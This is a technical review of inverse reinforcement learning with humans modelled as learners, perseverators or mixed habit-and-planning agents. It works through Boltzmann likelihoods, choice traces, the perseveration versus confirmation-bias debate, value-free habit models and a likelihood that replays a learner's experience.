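# Inverse reinforcement learning with learning-agent and mixed-controller models of humans

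## Inferring reward from behaviour, and two kinds of control

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, given a model of how reward produces behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer supplies the reward, a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for IRL in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind, finding out what a person or animal is trying to achieve and teaching a machine by demonstration when a task's goal is hard to write down. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a function describing travellers' route preferences. The resulting recommendations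 improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

The demonstrator is the person or agent whose behaviour is seen, and the observer is the system that infers the reward. To do this, the observer uses a human model, an assumed map from a reward function (and, where relevant, past experience) to choice probabilities. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe using such a model forward, to predict choices from goals, and in reverse, to infer goals from choices. They add that designers of interactive systems commonly assume a rational human with some randomness, and that people are not rational in this sense. A wrong human model does more damage in reverse because the error is harder to detect. The person's next choice will expose a bad prediction, but often nobody has a correct account of what the person wants to compare with the inferred one.

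### The Boltzmann likelihood

Most IRL methods model the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the demonstrator is in a state s, such as a street corner, and takes an action a, such as turning left. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The reward function R gives a number for each action in each state, and a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value Q\*(s,a) covers later steps as well as the current one. It is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with each later step counting for γ times as much as the one before it.

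Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q\*(s′,a′)

The sum runs over possible next states and the maximum over the actions available there. A commuter may turn into a dull street because it leads somewhere good. The turn then has a high value even though the street has a low reward, but an observer sees only the turn.

Behaviour alone rarely settles the reward. Ng and Russell found that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal; a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Their remedy was a rule of thumb that picks the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the uncertainty instead. They start from a prior probability for each reward function and update it by Bayes' rule:

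P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The term P(behaviour | R) is the likelihood, and it is where the human model enters. Ramachandran and Amir let the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s,a′))

A demonstrator who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow value. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. The observer multiplies the probabilities of individual choices to get the probability of a sequence.

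Take someone who chooses between coffee and tea on 100 mornings and picks coffee 75 times. Suppose that one morning's drink has no bearing on the next, so that value and reward coincide. Dividing the probability of coffee by that of tea cancels the denominators, and taking logarithms leaves

β (R_coffee − R_tea) = ln(75/25) ≈ 1.10

If β is 1, coffee is worth 1.10 units more than tea. If β is 2, it is worth 0.55 more. The choices determine only the difference between the two rewards, since adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and they determine it only up to the scale set by β. An observer who fixes β at 1 can use Bayes' rule and the same counts to compare two hypotheses, that coffee is worth one unit more than tea and that the drinks are worth the same. The probability of choosing coffee each morning is 0.73 under the first hypothesis and 0.50 under the second. Three coffees and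 a tea favour the first by only about 1.7 to 1. With 75 coffees and 25 teas, the ratio is more than 400,000 to 1, but such confidence is justified only if the likelihood is right.

When actions have later consequences, inferring the reward takes more computation, because the observer must work out Q\* for every candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, keeping track of the current optimal policy and updating it whenever a step makes some other action better. They tested it on simulated agents in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One kind of agent had learned a near-optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their algorithm recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They could measure this because they had generated the true rewards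 themselves.

With real people, the usual test is how well the model predicts their behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a 2008 study by Ziebart and colleagues that applied a closely related likelihood to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out routes. This is good evidence that the method predicts routes, but weaker evidence that it recovers the drivers' rewards, since different rewards can predict the same route.

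### What the likelihood takes for granted

Ramachandran and Amir state two assumptions explicitly. The first is that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward rather than exploring. The second is that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or with earlier actions and observations. The demonstrator may have learned that policy by trial and error, provided the learning has stopped by the time the observer starts watching. Using Q\* also implies that the demonstrator in effect knows the true long-run values, because the demonstrator's choices respond to them. Since only Q\* appears in the exponent, value is the only thing that drives choice, and any other influence counts as noise.

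Ramachandran and Amir treat that noise as error in picking the best action. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same exponential formula for a person who makes no errors but responds to passing influences that the researcher cannot see. The two interpretations differ in how the person values the future, but both treat the noise on one occasion as independent of the noise on the next.

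Because the choices are treated as independent, their order doesn't affect the estimate. Someone who drank tea for 25 days and then coffee for 75 gets the same estimate, 1.10 divided by β, as someone who had the same 25 and 75 days in a mixed order. But the first person looks very much like someone who discovered coffee on day 26 and now has a far stronger preference for it than that estimate.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, describe a film recommender whose user tries several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. They point out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal humans held the human's policy fixed over time. A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes with the same probabilities on the first day as on the last, so Boltzmann rationality alone does not model learning.

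Human observers, like the algorithms, seem to assume that people plan. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which a commuter took the same route either twice or eight times, then opened a shortcut and asked which way the commuter would go. Most predicted the shortcut, including 94% of those who had seen two trips and 86% of those who had seen eight, so repetition had only a small effect. Gershman and colleagues compare this with studies of people in virtual mazes, where most participants missed half of the shortcuts after nine repetitions. The commuter experiment measured predictions of behaviour, not inferences about reward.

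Errors of this kind matter most when a machine acts on what it has inferred. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced assistance games, under the name in its title. In these games a human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The paper proves that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about the reward. Errors in the human model therefore directly affect what the robot does. In one of the paper's examples, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. Making 90 paperclips is the better choice once the robot's estimate of θ exceeds 5/9. Suppose the human is indifferent (θ = 0.5) but has made paperclips out of routine, and the robot concludes that θ is 0.6. It then makes 90 paperclips,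 worth 45 to the human, instead of the mixed batch, worth 50.

Recent work keeps this structure. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the human's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees the human's action but never the preference behind it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also starts from a human who knows the true goal and a robot that must infer it. The film-watcher who has not yet discovered thrillers does not fully know their own preferences, so neither model fits them.

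### Learning from prediction errors

A model of someone who is still learning needs a rule for how experience changes value estimates. The usual starting point is Q-learning, which Watkins proposed in 1989. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s,a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

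The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. In a task with many steps, the reward received also includes the discounted value of the state the learner has just reached. The learning rate α is the fraction of the error by which the learner corrects its estimate. When α = 1, the latest outcome replaces the old estimate entirely. When α is small, each outcome changes the estimate only slightly, so the estimate is an average over many past outcomes.

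In the coffee example, suppose the true reward is 1 for coffee and 0 for tea. With α = 0.2 and a starting estimate of zero, three cups of coffee raise the estimate for coffee to 0.20, then 0.36, then 0.49. If the person chooses by the exponential rule with β = 1 but uses these estimates in place of the true values, the chance of choosing coffee starts at 50%, reaches 62% after the third cup and eventually approaches 73%, although the reward never changes. An observer who applied the standard likelihood to choices made around the fourth morning would estimate coffee's advantage at about half its true size.

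Q-learning also requires exploration, which the standard likelihood rules out. Rawat and Rust note that its estimates converge to the true values only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including those that currently look bad, while the learning rate shrinks slowly enough. A learner who always takes the action with the highest estimate can settle on an inferior one and never find out.

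### Model-free and model-based control

To make a Q-learning update, the learner needs only the reward and the state that actually followed an action, not what the action leads to in general. Psychologists call this model-free control, which means choosing by stored action values learned from past rewards, without consulting a model of consequences. Model-based control means choosing by working out consequences from a model of the environment and the current worth of outcomes. The "model" in these two terms is in the demonstrator's head, as Dolan and Dayan (2013) specify in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, whereas the human model is the observer's model of the demonstrator.

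Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value changes only through further experience. Planning takes time and effort, but it can use new information immediately. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, give the example of learning to drive, where a beginner plans each manoeuvre but later changes gear without thinking.

The distinction comes from research on animal learning. For much of the early twentieth century, the dominant theories held that a rat learns to get through a maze as links between stimuli and responses grow stronger. Edward Tolman argued instead that the rat forms a map of the maze and uses it. Later experimenters addressed the dispute with a test called outcome devaluation, in which they made an outcome unwanted and then checked whether the animal continued the action that had earned it.

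*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the typical procedure. Rodents learn to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes that food undesirable to half of them, by feeding them their fill of it or pairing it with something unpleasant, and gives the other half the same treatment with a different food. Finally, all the rodents get the lever back, but pressing it no longer yields anything. The food must be withheld because otherwise a model-free animal would learn its lower value from prediction errors, and the two kinds of control would soon produce similar behaviour.

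Gershman and colleagues describe a study by Adams in which moderately trained rats stopped pressing a lever for food that had been paired with illness, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Dolan and Dayan report the same pattern in people, from an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that compared short and long training. But long training does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals with at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol after free access to it.

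A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the experimenter has spoiled the food is a problem for IRL. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice has to conclude, wrongly, that the rat wants the food as much as ever.

### Known rewards and unknown rewards

That advantage runs through most of the human evidence on learning and habit. In a typical experiment a person chooses repeatedly among options that pay points or money, and the researcher records every choice and every payment. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, formalise the analysis that follows. The person's values start at zero and move after each trial by a learning rate α towards the latest payment multiplied by a sensitivity β, and choice probabilities are exponential in those values. The researcher looks for the parameters that maximise

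P(choices | payments, α, β)

This closely resembles IRL. Both tasks use a sequence of choices, an exponential choice rule and a likelihood. But here the payments are known, and the task is to infer how the person learns. It also assumes that the person is trying to earn points, which is reasonable in a laboratory where points are exchanged for money.

An IRL observer has the choices and no payments. The reward function moves to the unknown side, usually in the company of the same parameters:

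P(R, α, β | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, α, β) × P(R, α, β)

Missing reward data is a bigger problem when the demonstrator is learning, because the person's estimates on day 40 depend on the rewards of the previous 39 days. The observer must reconstruct that history from the choices it produced. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this setup, in which the learner sees states, actions and rewards, and the observer sees only the states and actions. High sensitivity to small rewards can also look the same as low sensitivity to large ones, though an observer who knows the size of the rewards can tell them apart.

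When a learning model fits human choices well in a laboratory task, the fit is evidence that people choose roughly as the model describes. It does not show that anyone could run the model in reverse to recover rewards they did not already know. That has been tested mostly on simulated agents.

Three departures from the standard likelihood can each be written as a change to its exponent, βQ\*. If a person repeats earlier choices whatever their outcomes, the exponent gains a second term, a weight φ times a fading record of recent choices. If the person is still learning, their current estimates replace Q\*. If the person is under mixed control, a blend replaces Q\*, with a share w of model-based value and 1 − w of model-free value. Psychologists usually measure this blend with a two-step choice task. Any of the three could produce 75 coffees in 100 mornings. The person might be indifferent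 to coffee but have fallen into a routine in the first week, they might have taken 25 mornings to find out that they liked it, or they might be trying to give it up on their doctor's orders but reach for the coffee tin before remembering.

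## Repeating a choice without valuing it

Perseveration is a tendency to repeat earlier choices regardless of their outcomes. A perseverating coffee drinker has coffee today partly because they had it yesterday. If a guest had talked them into tea yesterday, they would be more likely to have tea today. A real preference also produces repetition, so an observer who ignores perseveration will tend to mistake its effects for a preference.

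Almost all the human evidence on perseveration comes from laboratory tasks with known payments, where the experimenter can see people repeat choices that do not pay.

### The choice trace

With perseveration, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(β Q_i + φ C_i) / Σ exp(β Q_j + φ C_j)

Here Q_i is the value the person puts on option i, and C_i is its choice trace, a decaying record of how often the person has recently chosen it. The weight φ sets how strongly the record influences the next choice. When φ is positive the person tends to repeat, when it is negative they tend to switch, and when it is zero the ordinary rule returns. After each choice, every trace moves a fraction τ of the way towards 1 or 0:

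C_i ← C_i + τ (chosen_i − C_i)

The term chosen_i is 1 for the option the person just picked and 0 for the others. The trace update has the same form as a one-step Q-learning update, with chosen_i in place of the reward. With τ = 0.2, three coffees in a row take the trace for coffee from 0 to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49, just as the estimated value of coffee rose in the earlier example. The trace and the value estimate rise together as long as every cup is good, but a bad cup lowers the value estimate while the trace keeps rising.

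When τ = 1, the trace holds only the last choice, so one cup of tea erases the record of a month of coffee. With a smaller τ, earlier choices stay in the trace, with less weight the older they are. At τ = 0.2, the latest choice has weight 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the tenth-last about 0.03. One cup of tea after a month of coffee then changes the trace only a little, and the person is likely to go back to coffee.

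### A run of coffees from someone who is indifferent

Suppose coffee and tea are equally rewarding and τ = 1. The values cancel, so the chance of repeating yesterday's drink is 1/(1 + e^−φ). A run of the same drink lasts 1 + e^φ mornings on average.

| φ | Chance of repeating | Average run | Variance of the coffee share, relative to φ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
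| 2 | 0.88 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 21.1 | 20.1 |

At any value of φ, this person drinks as much tea as coffee over many years, but they may not over 100 mornings. The last column follows from the correlation between one morning and the next, which makes the variance of the coffee share e^φ times what it would be with independent choices, provided the record is long compared with a run. At φ = 3, 100 mornings provide about as much information as five independent choices. The standard deviation of the coffee share is about 21 percentage points instead of 5, so 75 coffees in 100 mornings would not be unusual for someone with no preference between the drinks.

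An observer who leaves out φ will be far too confident about what the person prefers. A person might choose 30 coffees, 10 teas, 25 coffees, 15 teas and 20 coffees, in that order, which again makes 75 coffees and 25 teas. With β = 1, the Boltzmann likelihood favours a one-unit preference for coffee over indifference by more than 400,000 to 1. If the person has φ = 3 and the observer includes it, the same 100 choices favour that preference by only about 2 to 1.

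More data cure the overconfidence, but they do not cure a second error. Suppose the person does prefer coffee, by an amount d, with β still at 1. The preference lengthens the runs of coffee and shortens the runs of tea, so it counts twice. In the long run the ratio of coffees to teas is

(1 + e^(φ+d)) / (1 + e^(φ−d))

With φ = 0 this is e^d, as in the Boltzmann rule, and as φ grows it approaches e^(2d). A person with φ = 3 who settles at 75% coffee has a preference of about 0.58. An observer who omits φ will correctly infer that the person prefers coffee, but will estimate the preference at 1.10, nearly double its actual size, however long they watch.

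The order of the choices can reveal perseveration, but the Boltzmann likelihood ignores order. The sequence above contains 95 repeats and 4 switches. If the drinks are equally good, the best estimate of φ is ln(95/4), or about 3.2.

With gradual traces, the order of choices is less informative. If φ is greater than 2 and τ is small, a routine can sustain itself because each coffee keeps the trace for coffee high, which makes more coffee likely. At φ = 3, the person ends up choosing one drink about 93% of the time, and which one depends on chance in the first weeks. This can last a very long time, during which the trace hardly moves, so the choices look like independent draws by someone who likes that drink a great deal. Telling this person from one with a stable taste is even harder when the observer pools choices from many people.

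### Perseveration or lopsided learning?

For several years, psychologists have debated a rival explanation of repetition, in which people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. A positive prediction error moves the value estimate by a learning rate α+, and a negative one by a smaller rate α−. If an option wins or loses one point with equal chance, its true average is zero, but a learner with α+ = 0.5 and α− = 0.2 will on average value it at (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.43. An untried alternative stays at its starting value of zero, so the learner keeps choosing the familiar option even with no tendency to perseverate.

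Which explanation is right matters for reward inference. The lopsided learner's choices follow value estimates, though overly optimistic ones, so a run of coffees is evidence of what this person currently believes about coffee. If the person is perseverating instead, the run need not reflect any belief about coffee.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, tried to separate the two. In their task, people choose between paired abstract symbols, each of which wins or loses 10 points, and each pair comes up 24 times in a session. In one pair, both symbols win half the time. In two pairs, one symbol wins 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last pair, the chances of winning are 83% and 17%, and they swap halfway through. One version shows only the chosen symbol's outcome, and the other shows both.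 When people see both outcomes, researchers look for confirmation bias, which means learning more from outcomes that support the choice, including losses for the unchosen symbol.

Sugawara and Katahira first simulated agents whose parameters they had set. Some agents perseverated, with φ = 1.5, and learned equally from good and bad outcomes. Fitting their choices with a model that had two learning rates but no choice trace gave a higher α+ than α−. Other agents had α+ = 0.5, α− = 0.2 and no perseveration. Fitting their choices with a model that had a choice trace but only one learning rate gave a positive φ, or a negative φ when the agents' two rates were swapped. So if the fitted model leaves out one process, its effects can be mistaken for the other. In these simulations, a hybrid model with two learning rates and a choice trace recovered the agents' true parameters.

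The task was then run on the web with 143 people in each version. When the model had no choice trace, the familiar bias appeared clearly in both versions. With a trace of only the last choice, the bias shrank but remained significant. With a gradual trace, it vanished in both versions. A model with gradual perseveration and a single learning rate fitted best when people saw both outcomes, and tied with the gradual hybrid when they saw only one.

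The length of the trace explains part of the earlier disagreement. In 2017, Palminteri and colleagues compared lopsided learning with perseveration and favoured lopsided learning, but their perseveration model looked back only one choice. When Sugawara and Katahira reanalysed those data, from 20 people per version, the bias disappeared in the version that showed people one outcome. In the version that showed both outcomes, a weak overall pattern remained (p = 0.03), but the differences between individual learning rates were no longer significant.

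A second published dataset gave the opposite result. Niv and colleagues had reported in 2012 that its 16 participants learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. This bias was just as large in the hybrid model, and φ was close to zero. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that the forced choices in that experiment may have weakened the influence of past choices, and that its mixture of safe and risky options may have encouraged unequal learning from good and bad surprises. An observer therefore can't assume that a value of φ estimated in one task will hold in another.

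Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, replied with a larger reanalysis of nine experiments, with 363 people and 126,192 choices. Adding gradual perseveration to the model significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained across the experiments as a whole and in most of them individually. This evidence suggests that people both perseverate and learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices.

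That conclusion depends on the hybrid model correctly separating the effects of the two processes. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) found in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration* that it does not. They fitted a model with perseveration but equal learning rates to every participant in ten published experiments, then used the fitted parameters to simulate 1,001 datasets per participant, none with asymmetric learning. When they fitted the hybrid model to these datasets, the fits showed a spurious confirmation bias in nearly every experiment and underestimated φ. Sugawara and Katahira's simulations had covered one task and one set of parameter distributions, and their reassuring result does not carry over to the other tasks.

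Part of the error comes from a common fitting method that uses a prior favoring values of φ near zero. People in these experiments mostly have a positive φ, so the prior pulls the estimate down, and the fitted learning rates then account for the remaining repetition. Removing the prior reduces the error but does not eliminate it, because the datasets are too small. Most of these experiments collect a few hundred choices per person. In simulations of one common task, the false bias stayed significant until a dataset reached about 7,000 choices without the prior, or around 100,000 with it.

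Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test: whether the estimated bias is greater than the false bias that perseveration alone would produce in the same experiment, not just greater than zero. Five of the ten experiments pass when the bias is measured as the difference between the two learning rates, and four pass when that difference is divided by their sum. Neither of Sugawara and Katahira's web experiments passes, which supports their reading of their own data. The 2017 experiment in which people saw both outcomes passes on both measures, which goes against their reading of that experiment. Over all ten experiments together, the bias is clearly significant, with a difference between the learning rates of around 0.1.

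The hybrid model still yielded a positive confirmation bias when fitted to a simulated population whose members differed in φ and, on average, tended to switch rather than repeat. Strong repeaters distort the estimate more than strong switchers do, so the errors do not cancel in the average.

*Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 people with pathological gambling and 29 with obsessive-compulsive disorder with 34 healthy people. When participants were trying to win points, a model with two learning rates fitted all three groups best. Both patient groups learned less than the healthy group from disappointing outcomes, and the gamblers also learned more from good ones. When participants were trying to avoid losses, a model with perseveration fitted best.

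Suzuki and colleagues tested whether their method could identify a model that combines perseveration with separate learning rates. When they simulated choices from this model, it was identified as the best fit with probability 0.47, and the simpler model with perseveration and a single learning rate with probability 0.37. They therefore left the combined model out of the main comparison, and report that including it does not change the differences between groups. However, their perseveration term favours repeating only the last choice, and Sugawara and Katahira had found that such a short choice trace leaves a false learning bias. The reported differences may be real, but the model comparison cannot rule out that some patients have a stronger tendency to repeat choices.

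We can also compare the two accounts by asking which tendency would be useful. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, let simulated learners evolve in a variety of environments. Learning more from good surprises was stable in many of these environments, while gradual perseveration emerged less reliably. This is a reason to expect some lopsided learning in evolved animals, but it is weak evidence about any particular person. Perseveration has better direct support. Sugawara and Katahira found it in their web sample and in the 2017 data, and it appears in other species too. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* compares 13 models of mouse choices, and the five best all include perseveration.

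A better experiment could distinguish confirmation bias from perseveration where better statistics cannot. Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose one with four options whose payments vary around a mean. Two have a high mean and two a low one, and within each pair one option varies more than the other. People first learn by choosing between a high and a low option and seeing both outcomes. Then they choose between options with the same mean, without feedback. A learner with a confirmation bias gives extra weight to the best results of the high options, which they mostly chose, and to the worst results of the low options, which they mostly rejected. They should therefore prefer the more variable of the high pair and the steadier of the low pair. A perseverating learner has chosen the options within each pair about equally often, so they should be indifferent between them. So far this prediction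 rests on simulations.

### Habits that store no value

Up to this point perseveration may look like a nuisance of laboratory button-pressing. Some psychologists think it is what a habit is.

The usual computational account, as Gershman and colleagues describe it, identifies habit with model-free control. *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) returns to an older idea, that a situation can trigger an action directly, without an estimate of the action's value. In its model, habits strengthen because the animal has recently taken the action, whatever the outcome. The simulated habits survive outcome devaluation and also contingency degradation, a test in which the outcome no longer depends on the action. The same mechanism produces perseveration in tasks with repeated choices.

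A system that only copies past behaviour needs something else to choose well at the start. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe a goal-directed system that learns values and makes most of the early choices. The habit system strengthens whatever action the agent takes, no matter which system selected it, so it gradually takes over selecting the actions that the goal-directed system favours.

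In one simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the reward rates swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better. The habit system keeps favouring A long after the swap, and shifts to B only once the agent has been choosing B consistently.

An observer can infer less from a value-free habit than from a stored value. If a rat keeps pressing for spoiled food, a model-free account lets the observer conclude that the rat used to value the food, while a value-free account supports only the conclusion that the rat used to press. The rat in this experiment originally pressed because it was hungry, so the conclusion that it once valued the food is correct. But a commuter who took up a route because of roadworks could have an equally strong habit, and an observer could infer nothing from it about which streets the commuter likes or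 used to like.

The simulations show that habits without values can reproduce known findings, but other models can too. Nebe and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They varied how often people made a response during training and found that more frequent responses led to stronger habits. This kind of habit had little relation to measures of habit that depend on value.

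Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point to contrary evidence from an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each leading to a different outcome. Devaluing an outcome had no effect on the individual actions, which looked like habits, but the rats performed the whole sequence leading to that outcome less often. If habits are chunks of behaviour like these sequences, at least some of them are sensitive to value. An observer who looks only at single actions could conclude that the rat is acting out of habit and miss a goal that is clear from the whole sequence.

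### Habit alongside working memory

*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (Collins, 2025) provides the most detailed human evidence for value-free repetition, drawn from seven datasets with 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In the main task, people see one picture at a time and learn from right-or-wrong feedback which of three keys goes with it. Each block contains two to six pictures. A person can remember the last result for each of two pictures, but six overload working memory, so people must rely more on whatever slower kind of learning they have.

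Each picture has two wrong keys. Someone who learns from "incorrect" should avoid a wrong key they have already tried, so their later mistakes should more often be on the other one. People behaved this way when there were few pictures. With six pictures, their errors showed no sensitivity to past failures in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets the pattern reversed late in learning, and people's errors tended to be ones they had made before.

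Standard value learning cannot easily produce this. Collins tried versions in which the slow process ignored bad outcomes completely, and they still predicted too much avoidance of old errors, because working memory keeps contributing a little even when it is overloaded. Something has to push back towards the mistakes. A slow process with the following update for the chosen key does so:

H ← H + α (1 − H)

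The association H between a picture and a key grows every time the person presses that key for that picture, whether the choice is right or wrong. H is thus a separate choice trace for each picture. In the best-fitting model, an error could slow the growth of H but never reduce H. A model combining this trace with working memory fitted better than one combining value learning with working memory in all six datasets from this task. The result also held in a seventh dataset, from 34 people, where the feedback was sometimes misleading and integrating rewards over many trials would have helped.

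If people learn this way, their choices can still look like value learning, which may explain why models of value learning have fitted them so well. Collins simulated the habit process in a simple choice between two options. Alone, it performed at chance however good the better option was. When working memory controlled half of the choices, the habit process came to favour the better option in much the same graded way as a value learner, because it repeated choices that memory had steered towards reward. In a task with only two options, an observer could easily mistake this for averaging rewards.

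Collins does not rule out value learning in the brain. A model with working memory, habit and value learning also reproduced the pattern of errors. Adding value learning did not improve the fit, but other tasks might reveal a role for it. The two-part model will probably also need revision. *Hybrid neural-cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026) finds, in a large dataset of human choices, that successful models need flexible memories that hold a rich record of the past. This is evidence against all models that only adjust a single reward prediction up or down.

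Collins's result suggests that how often a person repeats an action can still help an observer infer reward, as long as memory has been guiding the choices, even though the habit itself stores no information about reward. This evidence is least reliable when the person has a lot to keep track of, because old mistakes then persist. If someone pressed the same wrong key five times for the same picture, an observer using the Boltzmann likelihood would conclude that the person liked that key.

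### Adding repetition to reward inference

None of the IRL methods introduced so far has a perseveration term. Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a stationary policy excludes one, at least when the state does not record earlier choices. Adding the term is straightforward in principle. The observer infers the reward together with the parameters of repetition:

P(R, β, φ, τ | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, β, φ, τ) × P(R, β, φ, τ)

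Perseveration is in one respect easier for an observer to model than learning, because a choice trace depends only on the choices, while a learner's value estimates depend on rewards the observer cannot see. Given τ and a record that goes back far enough, the observer can compute every trace exactly.

φ is hard to estimate well. Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that, in tasks with known payments, a prior centred on zero made the estimate of φ too small, and the fitted learning rates then accounted for the remaining repetition. When rewards are unknown, the inferred reward function could account for it too. An observer who starts out sceptical about perseveration should therefore expect to overstate how much people like what they usually do. The size of this effect has not been measured, since the experiments all had known payments. Vidal-Perez and colleagues also mention three other possible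 explanations for repetition: learning rates that fall as a person gains experience, random noise in learning, and the possibility that choosing something makes a person like it more.

Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, found some evidence for that last possibility. In their experiment, 148 people chose repeatedly between pairs of cartoon characters, and the chosen character either smiled or looked disappointed. In one kind of pair, whichever character a participant picked first then smiled only 10% of the time, while the other smiled 50% of the time. Some participants kept choosing the unresponsive character, which simulations and model fits both linked to strong perseveration. Only these participants rated that character as more attractive after the task than before.

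The participants sorted themselves into the two groups, so the persistent ones may have seen something in the character that their first rating did not capture. But if repetition does create liking, an observer who infers preference from a run of choices would be wrong at first and become right by the end of the run.

If the observer includes the choice traces in the description of the state, the term φC_i has the same effect on a single choice as a bonus reward of (φ/β)C_i for repeating the usual choice. When people do not look ahead, the two explanations give every sequence of choices the same probability, so no amount of choice data can distinguish someone who is indifferent between coffee and tea but tends to repeat past choices from someone who enjoys having the same drink every day. The difference matters to an assistant that has run out of coffee, because tea would disappoint only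 the second person.

Valuing sameness and merely repeating past choices can lead to different behavior when people plan. Someone who values sameness has a reason to think about which routine they are starting, so they might refuse a free week of an expensive coffee because they would miss it afterwards. Someone who merely repeats past choices would take the free week and then probably keep buying the expensive coffee.

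## Likelihoods for a person who is still learning

A learner's value estimates depend on past rewards, which the observer is trying to infer. The observer can still model the learning by assuming one candidate reward function at a time. If the observer assumes that coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, it can assign a reward to every cup the person has drunk and work out what the person would have learned from it.

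If the person starts from estimates of zero, the observer learns nothing from the first cup, since the person was equally likely to choose it whatever their tastes. The observer learns only a little from the next few, because the estimates are still small.

### Replaying the person's experience

For a sequence of T choices, the likelihood is

P(a₁, …, a_T | R) = Π exp(β Q_t(s_t,a_t)) / Σ exp(β Q_t(s_t,a′))

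The product runs over the choices, and each sum runs over the actions available at the time. This likelihood differs from the Boltzmann likelihood only in replacing Q\* with Q_t, the estimates the person would hold just before choice t if R were their reward. The order of the choices now matters because each outcome affects only the choices after it.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, apply this to tasks with many steps. Their observer watches a series of trajectories, each one attempt at the task, and sees the outcomes but not how much the person liked them. The observer begins with a list of candidate reward functions, a prior probability for each, and one simulated learner per candidate. All the simulated learners start with the same value estimates. For each trajectory the observer then does the following:

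1. Turn each simulated learner's current estimates into choice probabilities with the exponential rule.
2. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that each learner gives to the actions the person really took.
3. Add that total to the candidate's log-probability, which begins at the log of its prior.
4. Fill in the rewards that the trajectory would have brought under each candidate.
5. Update each simulated learner on those rewards.

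The method scores each of the person's actions before updating the simulated learners on its outcome, so the score never depends on an outcome the person had not yet seen. The simulated learners all learn from the person's actual experience rather than choosing their own actions, and they differ only in the rewards they assign to that experience.

The simulated learners in the paper move their estimate for an action by a fraction 1/(N+1) of the prediction error, where N is the number of times they have taken that action in that state, including the latest. The first visit moves the estimate halfway to the reward, and the second moves it a third of the way. After N visits, the estimate is the average of the N rewards and the initial estimate of zero. A constant learning rate α would give recent rewards more weight.

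This takes less computation than ordinary IRL in one respect, because the observer only has to repeat some arithmetic for each candidate reward instead of solving the task to find Q\*. But the list of candidates must be short, and the observer must already know β, the learning rule and the starting estimates.

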